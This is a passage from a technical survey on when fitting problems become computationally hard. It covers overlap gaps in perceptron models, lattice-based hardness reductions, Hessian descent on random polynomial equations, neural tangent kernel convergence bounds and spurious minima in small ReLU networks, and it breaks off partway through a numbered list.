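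At κ = 1 the gap seems much smaller. Solutions exist up to about 1.816 examples per weight, and Gamarnik and colleagues prove that pairs of solutions have an overlap gap from 1.71 and groups of three from 1.667. Stojnic estimates the algorithmic threshold at 1.59 to 1.60, using the same series of levels as for the negative perceptron. The second level gives δ_s exactly. At higher levels, parameters that had been in decreasing order no longer are, and the estimate falls towards a limit that Stojnic interprets as δ_alg. This interpretation is unproven, but a separate replica calculation gives a similar value, about 1.58, for the point where the rare clusters start to break up. At κ = 0.1, Stojnic's small-κ formula gives a density of about 0.024, a little below the order at which the overlap gap appears.

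Changing the constraint can make the overlap gap occur at almost every density where solutions exist. Benedetti and colleagues study the square-wave perceptron, in which allowed and forbidden intervals for each projection alternate along the number line. As the intervals become narrower, the maximum density δ at which solutions exist approaches 1, the upper bound from a counting argument, while the density at which the overlap gap begins tends to zero. When the intervals are very narrow, even two similar sign vectors satisfy a constraint almost independently, each with probability one half. As in number partitioning, groups of m similar solutions then disappear for δ above 1/m, and m can be arbitrarily large.

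Stable algorithms can therefore need arbitrarily many weights per example to fit the data easily, even though one weight per example is nearly enough for a solution to exist. In experiments with 4,000 weights, a message-passing algorithm stopped finding solutions at a density close to the estimated start of the overlap gap when the intervals had width 1.5, and somewhat below it when they were narrower. That difference may not be real, because the estimates come from a replica calculation that becomes inconsistent for larger groups of solutions. With very wide intervals, the model becomes the one-sided perceptron at zero margin. The same calculation then gives a gap for groups of four solutions starting at a density of about 0.784, just above the densities that heuristics reach.

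### Hardness from lattice problems

An overlap gap rules out only certain classes of algorithms. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) rules out every polynomial-time algorithm for part of the symmetric model, under a hardness assumption about three standard lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The problems are finding a full set of short independent lattice vectors, estimating how far a point can be from the lattice, and finding a lattice point near a given target. The assumption is that for every polynomial approximation factor, at least one of these takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

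Bansal and Spencer's algorithm reaches a margin κ of order √δ. Under the assumption, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach δ^(1/2 + ε), for any fixed ε > 0, when d is a large enough power of n. This holds even for algorithms that succeed with only a small probability, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The conjecture of Gamarnik and colleagues is therefore nearly correct in this range if the lattice problems are hard. The proof turns a perceptron solver into a method for shortening lattice vectors. In simplified form:

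1. Start with any lattice in n dimensions and a basis of long vectors. The basis divides space into identical cells.
2. Draw d Gaussian vectors that are long enough for their positions within the cells to be almost uniformly random. These positions form an n × d matrix that contains almost no trace of the original lattice.
3. Give this matrix to the perceptron solver, which returns d signs. The signed sum of the positions is close to zero in every coordinate.
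4. Add up the original Gaussian vectors with the same signs, and subtract the small remainder from step 3. The result is a lattice vector, and it is shorter than the basis vectors if the solver's margin was small enough.

Repeating this produces shorter and shorter vectors, so a fast solver for random perceptrons would also solve hard problems on every lattice. This reduction from worst-case to average-case problems is a kind of evidence of hardness that seems unattainable for large cliques.

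In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on module lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial. Module lattices have extra algebraic structure and underlie several encryption standards. The algorithm does not affect the assumption above, because that assumption concerns arbitrary lattices and ordinary computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on systems that use either kind of lattice. Other results in the same announcement strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

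A more serious limitation is that the reduction needs many more weights than examples. In the simplified version, ε = 0.1 already requires d to grow faster than n^6, so the constraint density δ tends to zero. Most of the results above assume a fixed δ. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open whether lattice problems can also explain the gap at fixed δ or in the one-sided model.

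## Random systems with more unknowns than equations

Fitting a model with squared loss means solving a system of equations, one for each training example. When the equations are random, the computational gap depends mainly on their degree. Linear systems have no gap, and for one family of quadratic systems worked out below, any gap is smaller than half a percent. At very high degree, solutions exist at densities where no Lipschitz algorithm can find them.

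### Regression as a system of equations

For an example with input a_i and label y_i, the equation is F_i(x) = 0, where F_i(x) = y_i − f(a_i; x) is the residual of a model f with parameters x. In the random equations of Montanari and Subag, each residual is a polynomial in the d entries of a unit vector x. All coefficients are independent Gaussians, and one function describes their sizes:

ξ(t) = ξ_0 + ξ_1 t + ξ_2 t² + …

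Here ξ_k is the variance that the degree-k terms contribute to F_i(x) when x has length one. The constant terms, with variance ξ_0, act like labels that the other terms have to cancel.

If the equations are linear, existence and tractability coincide. The shortest solution of n linear equations has squared length of about (ξ_0/ξ_1) · δ/(1 − δ), where δ = n/d. If this is at most one, we can add a vector that leaves every equation unchanged until the total length is one. If it is more than one, no solution fits on the sphere. So solutions exist, and linear algebra finds them, up to

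δ = ξ_1/(ξ_0 + ξ_1),

which is one equation for every two unknowns when ξ_0 = ξ_1.

The two thresholds also coincide when the higher-degree terms are weak enough. For near-solutions (points whose average squared residual is as small as we like), the condition in Montanari and Subag's proof is

ξ(1)ξ′(1) ≥ ξ′(1)² + ξ(1)ξ″(1).

With ξ_0 = ξ_1 = 1 and added quadratic terms, this holds up to ξ_2 = 1/4. The common threshold is ξ′(1)/ξ(1), which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as ξ_2 goes from 0 to 1/4. The quadratic terms therefore make more systems solvable, and the algorithm solves these as well.

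### Descending along curvature

Montanari and Subag's algorithm is called Hessian descent, after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total squared error. Without linear terms, it works as follows:

1. Start at the centre of the sphere and take a short step in a random direction.
2. Compute the Hessian for directions perpendicular to the current position.
3. Find the direction in which the error curves downwards most strongly. Take a step of squared length s along it, with the sign that does not go uphill.
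4. Repeat until x has length one. Each step is perpendicular to the current position, so this takes about 1/s steps, however large d is.

The Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the slopes of the n equations and has no negative curvature, but its curvature is zero in d − n directions. The second is the sum of the equations' curvatures, each weighted by that equation's current residual. It behaves like a random symmetric matrix, so it has negative curvature in about half of all directions. As long as there are fewer equations than unknowns and some error remains, the algorithm can find a direction in which the full Hessian has negative curvature.

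This curvature weakens as the error falls, but only in proportion to the root-mean-square residual, which therefore falls at a fairly steady rate. It starts at √ξ_0. Until it reaches zero, its total drop over the walk is between √((1 − δ)/δ) · B and √(1/δ) · B, where

B = ∫ √ξ″(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

Setting A = B²/ξ_0, the algorithm's threshold lies between A/(1 + A) and A equations per unknown.

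The proof cannot treat the Hessian at the algorithm's current position as a fresh random matrix, because the algorithm used the equations to choose that position. But the probability that a given point lacks the expected negative curvature is about e^(−cd²), for some constant c. The ball contains about e^(Cd log d) distinguishable points, far fewer than e^(cd²), so with high probability every point in the ball has this curvature. If the equations have linear terms, the algorithm first runs a form of approximate message passing, then switches to following directions of negative curvature.

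### Why high degree can open a gap

If the equations have a constant and terms of a single degree p, then ξ(t) = ξ_0 + t^p and B = 2√((p − 1)/p), which is below 2 for every p.

The limit above which solutions cannot exist grows with p. Adding the n equations, each weighted by its constant, gives one equation whose non-constant part is again a random polynomial of degree p. In any solution, this polynomial has to cancel the constant part, which is about √(nξ_0). The polynomial's largest value on the sphere is M√d for some number M, so solutions cannot exist above M²/ξ_0 equations per unknown. The algorithm's threshold is at most B²/ξ_0, and is close to that bound when ξ_0 is large.

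| Degree p | Curvature descent, B | Largest value, M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 2.73 |

M grows like √(log p). A polynomial of degree p takes nearly independent values at points whose overlap is below 1 by much more than 1/p. The sphere therefore has roughly p^(d/2) points with nearly independent values, and the largest of that many Gaussian values is about √(d log p). A walk from the centre gets little information about where the largest value is, because high-degree terms are tiny inside the ball. For example, terms of degree 100 have a variance of 2^(−100) halfway through the walk, when the squared length is 1/2.

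Because M is only an upper limit on where solutions can exist, the table does not prove a gap at any particular degree. But Montanari and Subag also prove that solutions exist almost up to this limit when the degree p is very large, which gives the gap described at the start.

This gap appears when high-degree terms have to cancel constants of substantial size. High degree alone does not cause it. If the constants shrink to zero, A grows without limit and the algorithm's threshold approaches one equation per unknown. Subag had already proved that solutions exist up to n = d − 1 when the constant and linear terms are both missing. In that case every equation holds at the centre, and the walk only has to keep the error near zero as it moves outward.

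### From near-solutions to exact solutions

For any fixed accuracy, Hessian descent returns a near-solution, which need not lie close to an exact one. Newton's method can close the remaining distance if the starting point is good enough. It replaces each equation with its linear approximation at x, finds the shortest step v perpendicular to x that solves

F(x) + DF(x)v = 0,

moves to x + v, and rescales to length one. (DF is the matrix of first derivatives.) Close to a well-behaved solution, each round roughly squares the relative error, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001 and then 0.00000001.

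Newton's method needs the residuals to be small compared with the square of the smallest singular value of DF. This singular value measures how well the linear approximation can correct the worst combination of equations. At a point chosen in advance, it is about √ξ′(1) · (√d − √n), so a small but fixed average error would be enough for any δ below 1. But the output of Hessian descent depends on the equations, so one must prove separately that DF is well behaved there.

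Work on Smale's 17th problem usually uses this stricter standard. The problem asks for a fast average-case algorithm to solve random polynomial systems approximately. Researchers have solved the complex version, and Lairez gave a deterministic algorithm in 2017. One standard approach gradually changes an easy system into the given one while following a solution. Over the real numbers, two real solutions can meet and vanish along the way. Real solutions are also rarer. A system of 100 random quadratic equations in 101 unknowns has 2^100 complex solutions but only about 2^50 real ones, counting x and −x once. Montanari and Subag (2024), in *On Smale's 17th problem over the reals*, build on ideas from Hessian descent to find approximate solutions in a stronger sense, for a more restricted class of systems.

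### Gradient descent on quadratic equations

Gradient descent is simpler than Hessian descent but much harder to analyse. Montanari and Subag prove that it converges at low densities, where a solution lies close to the starting point. For the high-degree family with ξ_0 = γ log p, their proof covers densities only up to order 1/(γ(log p)²), compared with about 4/(γ log p) for Hessian descent. The proven rate of convergence is proportional to (√d − √n)², so it slows as n approaches d.

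Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Dynamical mean field theory for confluent tissues models and beyond*, tracked gradient descent on quadratic equations without requiring it to stay near its starting point. Each equation sets a random quadratic form equal to the same target p_0. The model comes from the physics of tissues whose cells fill all available space. The unknowns represent cell positions, and the equations represent target shapes. The tissue can flow like a liquid if solutions exist and is rigid otherwise.

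Dynamical mean-field theory is easier to use here than for the perceptron. The squared error of an equation is quadratic in its residual, so the representative random process is Gaussian and researchers can average over it exactly. The perceptron's one-sided penalty has a kink at the margin, so they have to sample the process numerically.

As p_0 rises, the replica method predicts that the solution set first becomes complex, with replica symmetry breaking, and later disappears. Kamali and Urbani integrated their equations numerically and found that gradient descent still reaches zero error after replica symmetry breaks, so a complex solution set doesn't by itself stop gradient descent.

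This complex region can be large. The system corresponds to ξ(t) = p_0² + t²/2, because only the combined size of the constants matters. With one equation for every four unknowns, a standard stability calculation gives these limits:

| Target p_0 | What happens at δ = 1/4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Replica symmetry breaks |
| 1.867 | Hessian descent stops finding near-solutions |
| 1.871 | Upper limit for the existence of near-solutions |

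The last two values come from Montanari and Subag's formulas. At p_0 = 1.867, solutions cannot exist above a density of 0.251, so the algorithm's threshold of 0.25 is within 0.4% of the limit. The formulas do not determine where between 1 and 1.871 gradient descent stops.

The geometry of the error landscape may not give that threshold either. Folena and Zamponi (2023), in *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses*, studied gradient descent on related random polynomials, where the goal is a low value (energy) rather than a common solution. For many polynomials that mix two degrees, the descent levelled off above the energy at which typical stationary points change from saddles to minima. Its end point also seemed to depend partly on its starting point, so a count of stationary points could not predict where it would end.

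### What stochastic gradient descent does in simulations

In simulations, stochastic gradient descent comes close to the limit of Hessian descent, though no theorem explains why. Montanari and Subag tested it on equations that are easier to simulate than the Gaussian model but have the same ξ. Each equation is an average of many nonlinear functions of random projections. For one cubic family, the predicted threshold is about 0.845 equations per unknown. With 200 unknowns, the average error stayed below 0.001 at ratios from 0.1 to 0.7 but not at 0.8 or 0.9. For another cubic family, the error that remained at ratios above the threshold also followed the prediction for Hessian descent.

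Montanari and Subag ran the algorithm twice from the same starting point, with the equations in a different random order each time. Below about 0.3 equations per unknown, both runs ended at almost the same solution. Above that density, the two solutions began to move apart well before the search failed, and near the failure threshold they were about as far from each other as from the starting point. For a randomized version of Hessian descent, the theory gives a sharp transition at about 0.351. A linear approximation around the starting point would predict nearly identical solutions from both runs, so it cannot describe the upper part of the range where the search succeeds.

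They also trained a small neural network, with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, on random labels. The Gaussian prediction for its training error was close when they multiplied the output by 1, and less accurate when they multiplied it by 2 or 5. They left the linear part of the activation function out of the calculation because that part depends on only 20 combinations of the network's 400 weights. Counting all 400 as separate unknowns would have overstated the network's flexibility.

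### Equations and inequalities

A generic system of n equations in d unknowns has no solutions once n reaches d, whereas the negative perceptron at κ = −1.5 can satisfy about 36 inequalities per dimension. The difficulty of the two problems therefore can't be compared by these densities, but it can be compared by the ratio between the density up to which solutions exist and the density up to which a search finds them.

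In both models this ratio can grow logarithmically. It is about (log p)/4 for the high-degree equations and log|κ| for the linear program on the negative perceptron. Both logarithms come from the number of distinct candidates on the sphere, which is about p^(d/2) for the equations and |κ|^d for the perceptron.

The evidence for a computational gap is much stronger for equations than for the perceptron. For the perceptron, the logarithmic gap is only the amount by which one linear program falls short, and gradient descent does better than that program. For equations, the hardness theorem of Montanari and Subag covers every algorithm with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Any such algorithm has an exponentially small chance of beating Hessian descent by a fixed amount. Continuous weights therefore do not guarantee that stable algorithms can find the solutions that exist.

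Small errors are also easier to repair with inequalities than with equations, because an algorithm can aim for a slightly stricter margin than required. An approximate solution to the equations becomes exact only if a method such as Newton's can correct all n residuals together.

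## Neural networks that stay close to their starting point

Gradient descent provably reaches zero training error exponentially fast on a wide enough neural network. The parameters hardly move during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model, and fitting it amounts to solving n linear equations. The first proofs required extremely wide networks. Newer proofs require only about as many parameters as examples, up to logarithmic factors, which confirms the weak form of the conjecture for a large class of networks. For the negative perceptron, however, the same argument works only up to one example per dimension, although at κ = −1.5 solutions probably exist up to about 36 examples per dimension.

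### Fitting as a linear system

Let f(θ) be the list of a network's outputs on the n training inputs, θ_0 its initial parameters and p the number of parameters. A perfect fit solves f(θ) = y. For small changes in θ,

f(θ) ≈ f(θ_0) + J(θ − θ_0),

where the Jacobian J is the n × p matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each parameter. Replacing f by this expansion turns the problem into n linear equations in p unknowns:

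J(θ − θ_0) = y − f(θ_0).

These equations have a solution for every y if J has rank n, which requires at least n parameters. But n parameters may not be enough, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) point out in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*. For example, if the output depends on only the first k parameters, the rank is at most k.

The error of the expansion grows like the square of the distance moved. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that the original equations have a solution near the linear one if

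4 · L · s ≤ σ.

Here L bounds how fast J changes as θ moves, s is the length of the shortest solution of the linear system, and σ is the smallest singular value of J. Suppose a one-parameter model with output θ + cθ² starts at θ_0 = 0 and has to reach an output of 1. The linear solution is θ = 1. The condition holds for c = 0.1, and the true solution is about 0.92. It fails for c = −0.5, where the output cannot exceed 0.5.

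### The eigenvalue that decides success

A solution close to the starting point is useful only if gradient descent goes there. Let z = y − f(θ) be the list of remaining errors, so that the training error is ‖z‖²/n. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent changes z at the rate

dz/dt = −(2/n) K z, where K = JJᵀ.

The n × n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry K_ij is the inner product of the gradients for examples i and j, which measures how much a step that changes one output also changes the other. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K and stays fixed, then

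‖z(t)‖² ≤ ‖z(0)‖² · e^(−4λt/n).

Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, states the same fact without reference to time. The squared length of the gradient is at least 4λ/n times the training error, so where λ is positive, the gradient is zero only at a perfect fit.

A small λ means that some combination of outputs is hard to change. Suppose two examples have gradients of length one with an inner product of 0.99. The eigenvalues of K are then 1.99 and 0.01, so gradient descent corrects the average of the two outputs 199 times faster than their difference. If the gradients are identical, λ is zero, and to first order no change in the parameters can alter the difference between the two outputs.

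K itself changes as the parameters move, so a proof must show that λ cannot fall to zero on the way. The standard argument uses the fact that σ = √λ:

1. As long as the smallest singular value of J stays above half its initial value σ, the parameters travel a total distance of at most 2‖z(0)‖/σ.
2. Over that distance, J changes by at most 2L‖z(0)‖/σ.
3. If this change is smaller than σ/2, the smallest singular value can never reach σ/2, so the bound in step 1 holds for the whole of training.

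The condition in step 3 is 4L‖z(0)‖ < λ, with λ measured at the start. If this holds, the training error falls at least as fast as e^(−λt/n). A large initial λ speeds up convergence and allows the kernel to change more.

There are two ways to meet this condition. One is to make the network wider, which lowers L. The other is to multiply the output by a large constant while keeping the initial outputs at zero. Multiplying by 100, for instance, raises L by a factor of 100 but λ by a factor of 10,000.

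### How much width the proofs need

Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in 2018 and studied networks of infinite width. In that limit, the kernel becomes a fixed matrix and training follows a linear equation, according to the summary in *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026).

A rough calculation shows how large the width m must be for the condition to hold in a two-layer network with a smooth activation function, inputs of length one and an output divided by √m. K is then an average over m random hidden units, so λ settles near a fixed value as m grows. L is at most of order √(n/m), because each unit contributes only a little to the output, and ‖z(0)‖ is of order √n. The condition therefore holds once m exceeds some multiple of n²/λ².

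The early theorems needed far more overparametrization. Du and colleagues proved convergence for two-layer ReLU networks with width of order n⁶/λ⁴. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song covered deep networks in which the width of every layer is a large polynomial in n. Cao and Gu required a width of order n⁷ for deep ReLU networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, according to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025). The same paper reports that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi needed only p > n². *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) proves that a width of order n²/λ² is enough.

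The table applies these results to n = 50,000 examples with d = 3,072 inputs each, the size of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. It omits constants, logarithms and λ. The last row gives the number of first-layer weights.

| Requirement | Order of the width | Hidden units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | n⁷ | 8 × 10³² |
| Du and colleagues | n⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* | n² | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
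| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n²/d | 800,000 |
| As many parameters as examples | n/d | 17 |

The constraint density δ = n/p is about 10⁻²⁷ with 10²⁸ hidden units and about 0.96 with 17. For comparison, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, notes that architectures designed for a million images have widths barely above 10⁴.

### Down to about one parameter per example

Two papers from 2020 brought the requirement close to the last row of the table. Daniely proved that stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network can memorize binary labels of random points with about n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, studied the linear model obtained by expanding a two-layer network in its md first-layer weights. For inputs uniform on a sphere, they proved that λ stays above a positive constant once md exceeds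 n by a power of log(md). In their simulations with d = 20, the kernel became invertible and the training error vanished almost exactly when md passed n.

The nonlinearity of the activation function keeps λ positive. Two random unit-length inputs in 3,072 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.018, and its cube is about 0.000006. An input's inner product with itself is 1, and so is the cube. The parts of the kernel that depend on high powers of the inner product are therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal. A linear activation has no such parts, and its kernel is singular when n exceeds d.

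This theorem does not show that 17 hidden units can fit CIFAR-10. Images are far from uniformly distributed, the logarithmic factors matter at this size, and the result concerns the linear model, which a real network follows only if its output has a suitable scale. The method does not require random inputs, however. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) studies networks that learn addition modulo p, where the inputs are highly structured. When the number of examples n is about p², a linearized network with width of order p, up to logarithms, can fit any consistent labels, while one with width below n/(3p) cannot fit some of them.

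Deep networks were harder to analyze. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) describes an argument that needs a width of order n⁴ in every layer, and later proofs still needed one layer with about n units. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) removed this requirement in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*. Their proof needs slightly more than n weights between the last two hidden layers, so each layer can have as few as about √n units. It also assumes a smooth activation function, well-behaved random inputs and layers that do not widen much with depth.

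Under these assumptions, they prove that gradient descent converges exponentially fast to zero error, but only from an unusual starting point. They duplicate the units of the last hidden layer with opposite output weights, so that the initial outputs are zero, and then multiply the variance of those weights by d³n². With 50,000 examples and 3,072 inputs, the output weights start out more than eight billion times their usual size. This is an extreme form of the scaling method described above. Such large weights may be an artefact of the proof, since four-layer ReLU networks in their experiments reached zero error at widths of order √n from an ordinary starting point, though those networks used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

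For arbitrary real-valued labels, a network generally needs about n parameters for a perfect fit to exist. The theorem of Bombari and colleagues therefore puts δ_alg within logarithmic factors of δ_s, which is close to the strong form of the conjecture. But these factors are too large to settle it, since the proof requires more than n(log n)⁸ weights, and (log n)⁸ is about 190 million at n = 50,000. The suspected gaps in the negative perceptron and the proven gaps in random equations are also only logarithmic, so a similar gap could easily fit within this bound.

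### Easy because almost linear

Critics object that these theorems avoid the non-convex problem. Near the starting point, the training error is almost a convex quadratic function, and convex problems are easy to solve with or without extra parameters. Zhou (2024), in *Optimization Dynamics in Mildly Overparametrized Models*, cites an argument by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach that networks that stay near their starting point essentially become linear functions.

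This objection is weaker against the conjecture than it sounds. Fitting a network with two hidden units can be NP-hard, and adding width makes the training error nearly convex around a random starting point, so overparametrization does make the problem tractable here. The result is also less trivial than solving for the last layer alone, which needs about n hidden units, because gradient descent adjusts the hidden layers and succeeds with far fewer units.

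The objection is stronger as a point about practice, because networks in the linearized regime barely change their internal features, which limits how well they predict. Montanari and Zhong show that when n lies well between d and d², the linearized network predicts new labels about as well as a regularized linear function of the inputs. With d = 3,072, d² is about 9.4 million, so 50,000 examples fall in this range. On uniformly random inputs, such a network could fit all 50,000 labels, including the noise, and still learn only the linear part of the signal.

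Poor prediction does not make a fit harder to find. But practical networks learn much richer features, so their parameters presumably move too far for the linear approximation to hold. As Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theorem for this regime may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning. Such a theorem would not explain why gradient descent also fits networks that do learn features.

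### One example per dimension on the negative perceptron

The negative perceptron shows how much the linearized argument misses. Montanari and colleagues note that solving one linear equation per example guarantees solutions only up to δ = 1, whatever the margin. But the linear program works up to δ = 15 at κ = −1.5 and δ = 741 at κ = −3. Linearization falls short because it uses one parameter per example, even though a random direction already satisfies most of the constraints. Montanari and colleagues add that linearization cannot detect a gap between δ_alg and δ_s. In this model, any such gap must lie above δ = 1, where linearization gives no information.

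For regression, this limitation hardly matters, since n generic equations in fewer than n unknowns have no solution. For classification, one can keep the linearized network and require only that its outputs have the correct signs. Ji and Telgarsky did this with the logistic loss and needed a width that grows only as a power of log n. The number of parameters can then be much smaller than n, so δ can be far above 1.

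However, the linearized network must be able to separate the two classes by a margin, and the required width grows as that margin shrinks. *Achieving Small Test Error in Mildly Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a few mislabelled examples can make the required size very large or infinite. Random labels are even harder to fit. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier with p generic features can separate only up to about 2p randomly labelled examples.

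### Proofs for networks that move further

Mean-field theory allows the parameters to move substantially. It divides the network's output by m instead of √m, so each unit must change much more to affect the output, and it describes a very wide network by the distribution of its units. Petit and Poon (2026) prove in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* that if training converges in the limit of infinite width, it converges to a global minimum. Their theorem covers attention layers, the main component of modern language models, as well as ordinary two-layer networks. They do not prove that training converges. Zhou notes that most results of this kind need an infinite or exponential number of units and give no polynomial bound on the training time.

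Other recent theorems apply to finite networks but reach weaker conclusions, which don't rule out a positive training error. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, requires only one wide layer near the output, with more units than the number of examples times the output dimension. The other layers can be narrow, and the step size need not shrink as the width grows. Gradient descent then approaches a stationary point from almost every starting point. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume is a perfect fit, but training might still converge to a point inside that set. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) drops all conditions on width, depth, data and starting point, and it too guarantees only a stationary point.

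Zhou's thesis studies "mildly overparametrized" models, which learn features and have polynomial size and training time. In one setting, a two-layer ReLU network learns to imitate a smaller one on Gaussian inputs. Once the larger network's error falls below a threshold that depends polynomially on the smaller network's complexity, gradient descent converges to a global minimum, and the larger network's hidden units end up pointing in the same directions as the smaller network's. The linearized argument cannot describe this movement toward specific directions.

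In another setting, a three-layer network learns the function max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), which no two-layer network of polynomial size can approximate. The first layer learns a multiple of ‖x‖, which the second layer then uses. Both results assume unlimited data and a target that the network can represent, so they do not give a density at which fitting becomes hard. A third result concerns noisy, finite data. For a linear function with few non-zero coefficients, written in a special non-linear parametrization, gradient descent first learns the signal and then memorizes the noise. This proves that exact fitting and feature learning can occur in the same training run, though in a model much simpler than a deep network.

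## Neural network landscapes and measured fitting limits

In small networks, one or two extra neurons can remove most of the spurious local minima that stop gradient descent. Sufficiently wide networks have no bad basins, though that alone doesn't make training fast. In one solvable model, perfect fits exist at a certain parameter count, but algorithms start to find them only with about 15% more parameters. Measurements of how much random data real networks can store range from about 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter and depend heavily on the training method, so they don't show how many perfect fits training misses.

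### Spurious minima in small ReLU networks

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks that add up the outputs of several ReLUs. They trained a network with m ReLUs to match the outputs of a target network with k ReLUs. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target's k weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The training error is an average over all possible inputs, as if the data were unlimited. When m ≥ k, a perfect fit always exists because the trained network can copy the target and set any spare weights to zero, so any failure to reach zero error is due to the search.

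For each pair of k and m up to 20, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious local minimum.

| ReLUs in the target, k | m = k | m = k + 1 | m = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |
| 20 | 94% | not tested | not tested |

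With k = 18, one extra ReLU raises the success rate from 10% to about 63%, and two raise it to 100%. But the failure rate with one extra ReLU rises steeply with k, so larger targets may need more than two extra ReLUs.

A run that seems stuck could just be moving very slowly. To rule this out, Safran and Shamir used exact arithmetic to check the points where gradient descent stopped. The slope there was almost zero, and the error curved upwards in every direction by enough to guarantee a true local minimum no more than about two millionths of a unit away. This gives a computer-assisted proof that spurious minima exist when m = k for every k from 6 to 20, and in several cases with m = k + 1. The result extends to inputs of any higher dimension, and to nearly all random targets of these sizes when the dimension is high enough.

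In the smallest example, with k = m = 6, five of the network's ReLUs nearly match five of the target's, but each tilts slightly towards the target's sixth. The network's remaining ReLU points partly away from the target's sixth. The error is about 0.6% of that of a network with all its weights at zero, yet every small change to the weights increases it.

### How one more neuron opens a way out

A short calculation shows why an extra ReLU helps. Let r(x) be the target's output minus the network's output on input x. At a local minimum, making an existing ReLU slightly stronger or weaker cannot reduce the error, so the average product of r and that ReLU's output is zero. Since r is the sum of the target's ReLUs minus the sum of the network's, this leaves

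E[r(x)²] = Σ_j E[r(x) · max(0, ⟨v_j, x⟩)],

where v_1, …, v_k are the target's weight vectors. The left side is positive unless the fit is perfect, so at least one term on the right is positive too. A new ReLU with weights εv_j, for that j and a small enough ε, then lowers the error. The old minimum is no longer a minimum once the network has a spare ReLU.

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves that adding a single neuron turns a non-global minimum into a saddle point, from which some directions lead downhill. The larger network can still have its own spurious minima, which is why some runs with m = k + 1 failed.

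Extra neurons also have a drawback. When m = k, the error is strongly convex around each perfect fit, so gradient descent converges quickly once it gets close. Safran and colleagues prove that with any extra neurons, the error isn't even convex there. It still behaves well in most directions, which is enough for a weaker convergence guarantee.

### Wide networks have no bad basins

A bad basin is a region of parameter space that contains no perfect fit and has higher error all around it. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, prove that wide enough networks have no bad basins. For a large class of networks below a threshold width, they construct a strict local minimum that is not global.

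The earlier construction with a random first layer suggests why. In a network with one hidden layer of at least n sigmoid units, a tiny change in the hidden weights from any starting point can give the matrix of hidden outputs rank n. With the hidden weights then fixed, the squared error is a convex function of the output weights and its minimum is zero, so moving the output weights in a straight line towards that minimum lowers the error all the way. The initial change may raise the error, but by as little as we like, so no starting point has a barrier of any fixed height around it.

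This argument proves that a path exists, but gradient descent may not follow it. For example, if every ReLU in a one-hidden-layer network is inactive on every training example, the gradient is zero and training never starts. If the network is wide enough, we can still easily reach a perfect fit by setting the output weights to zero, choosing new hidden weights, and then solving for the output weights. Gradient descent never takes the first two steps because they don't change the error.

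Saddle points can also make training extremely slow. Suppose the error curves downwards from a saddle with curvature −10⁻⁶, and training starts a millionth of a unit away along that direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by 1.0000001, so moving one unit away takes about 140 million steps. Even a convex error, which has no bad basins, can take arbitrarily long to minimize if it is nearly flat in some direction. Bounding the running time requires a lower limit on the slope wherever the error is positive, such as the one the eigenvalue condition provides for linearized networks.

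A loss landscape can also have spurious minima and still be easy to optimize in practice. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with six ReLUs and no extra ones, 99.7% of runs avoided these minima.

### Solutions first, successful training later

Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning through atypical phase transitions in overparameterized neural networks*, calculated separately when solutions appear and when algorithms should begin to find them. Each input has d random coordinates, and a hidden rule with d binary weights determines its label. Instead of the original input, the model receives p features, each the sign of a random combination of the coordinates, and gives each feature a weight of +1 or −1. One can therefore increase p while keeping the same n examples, as an engineer does when enlarging a network for a given data set.

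They used the replica method in two steps:

1. Calculate the typical number of solutions. The density δ = n/p at which this number reaches zero is δ_s.
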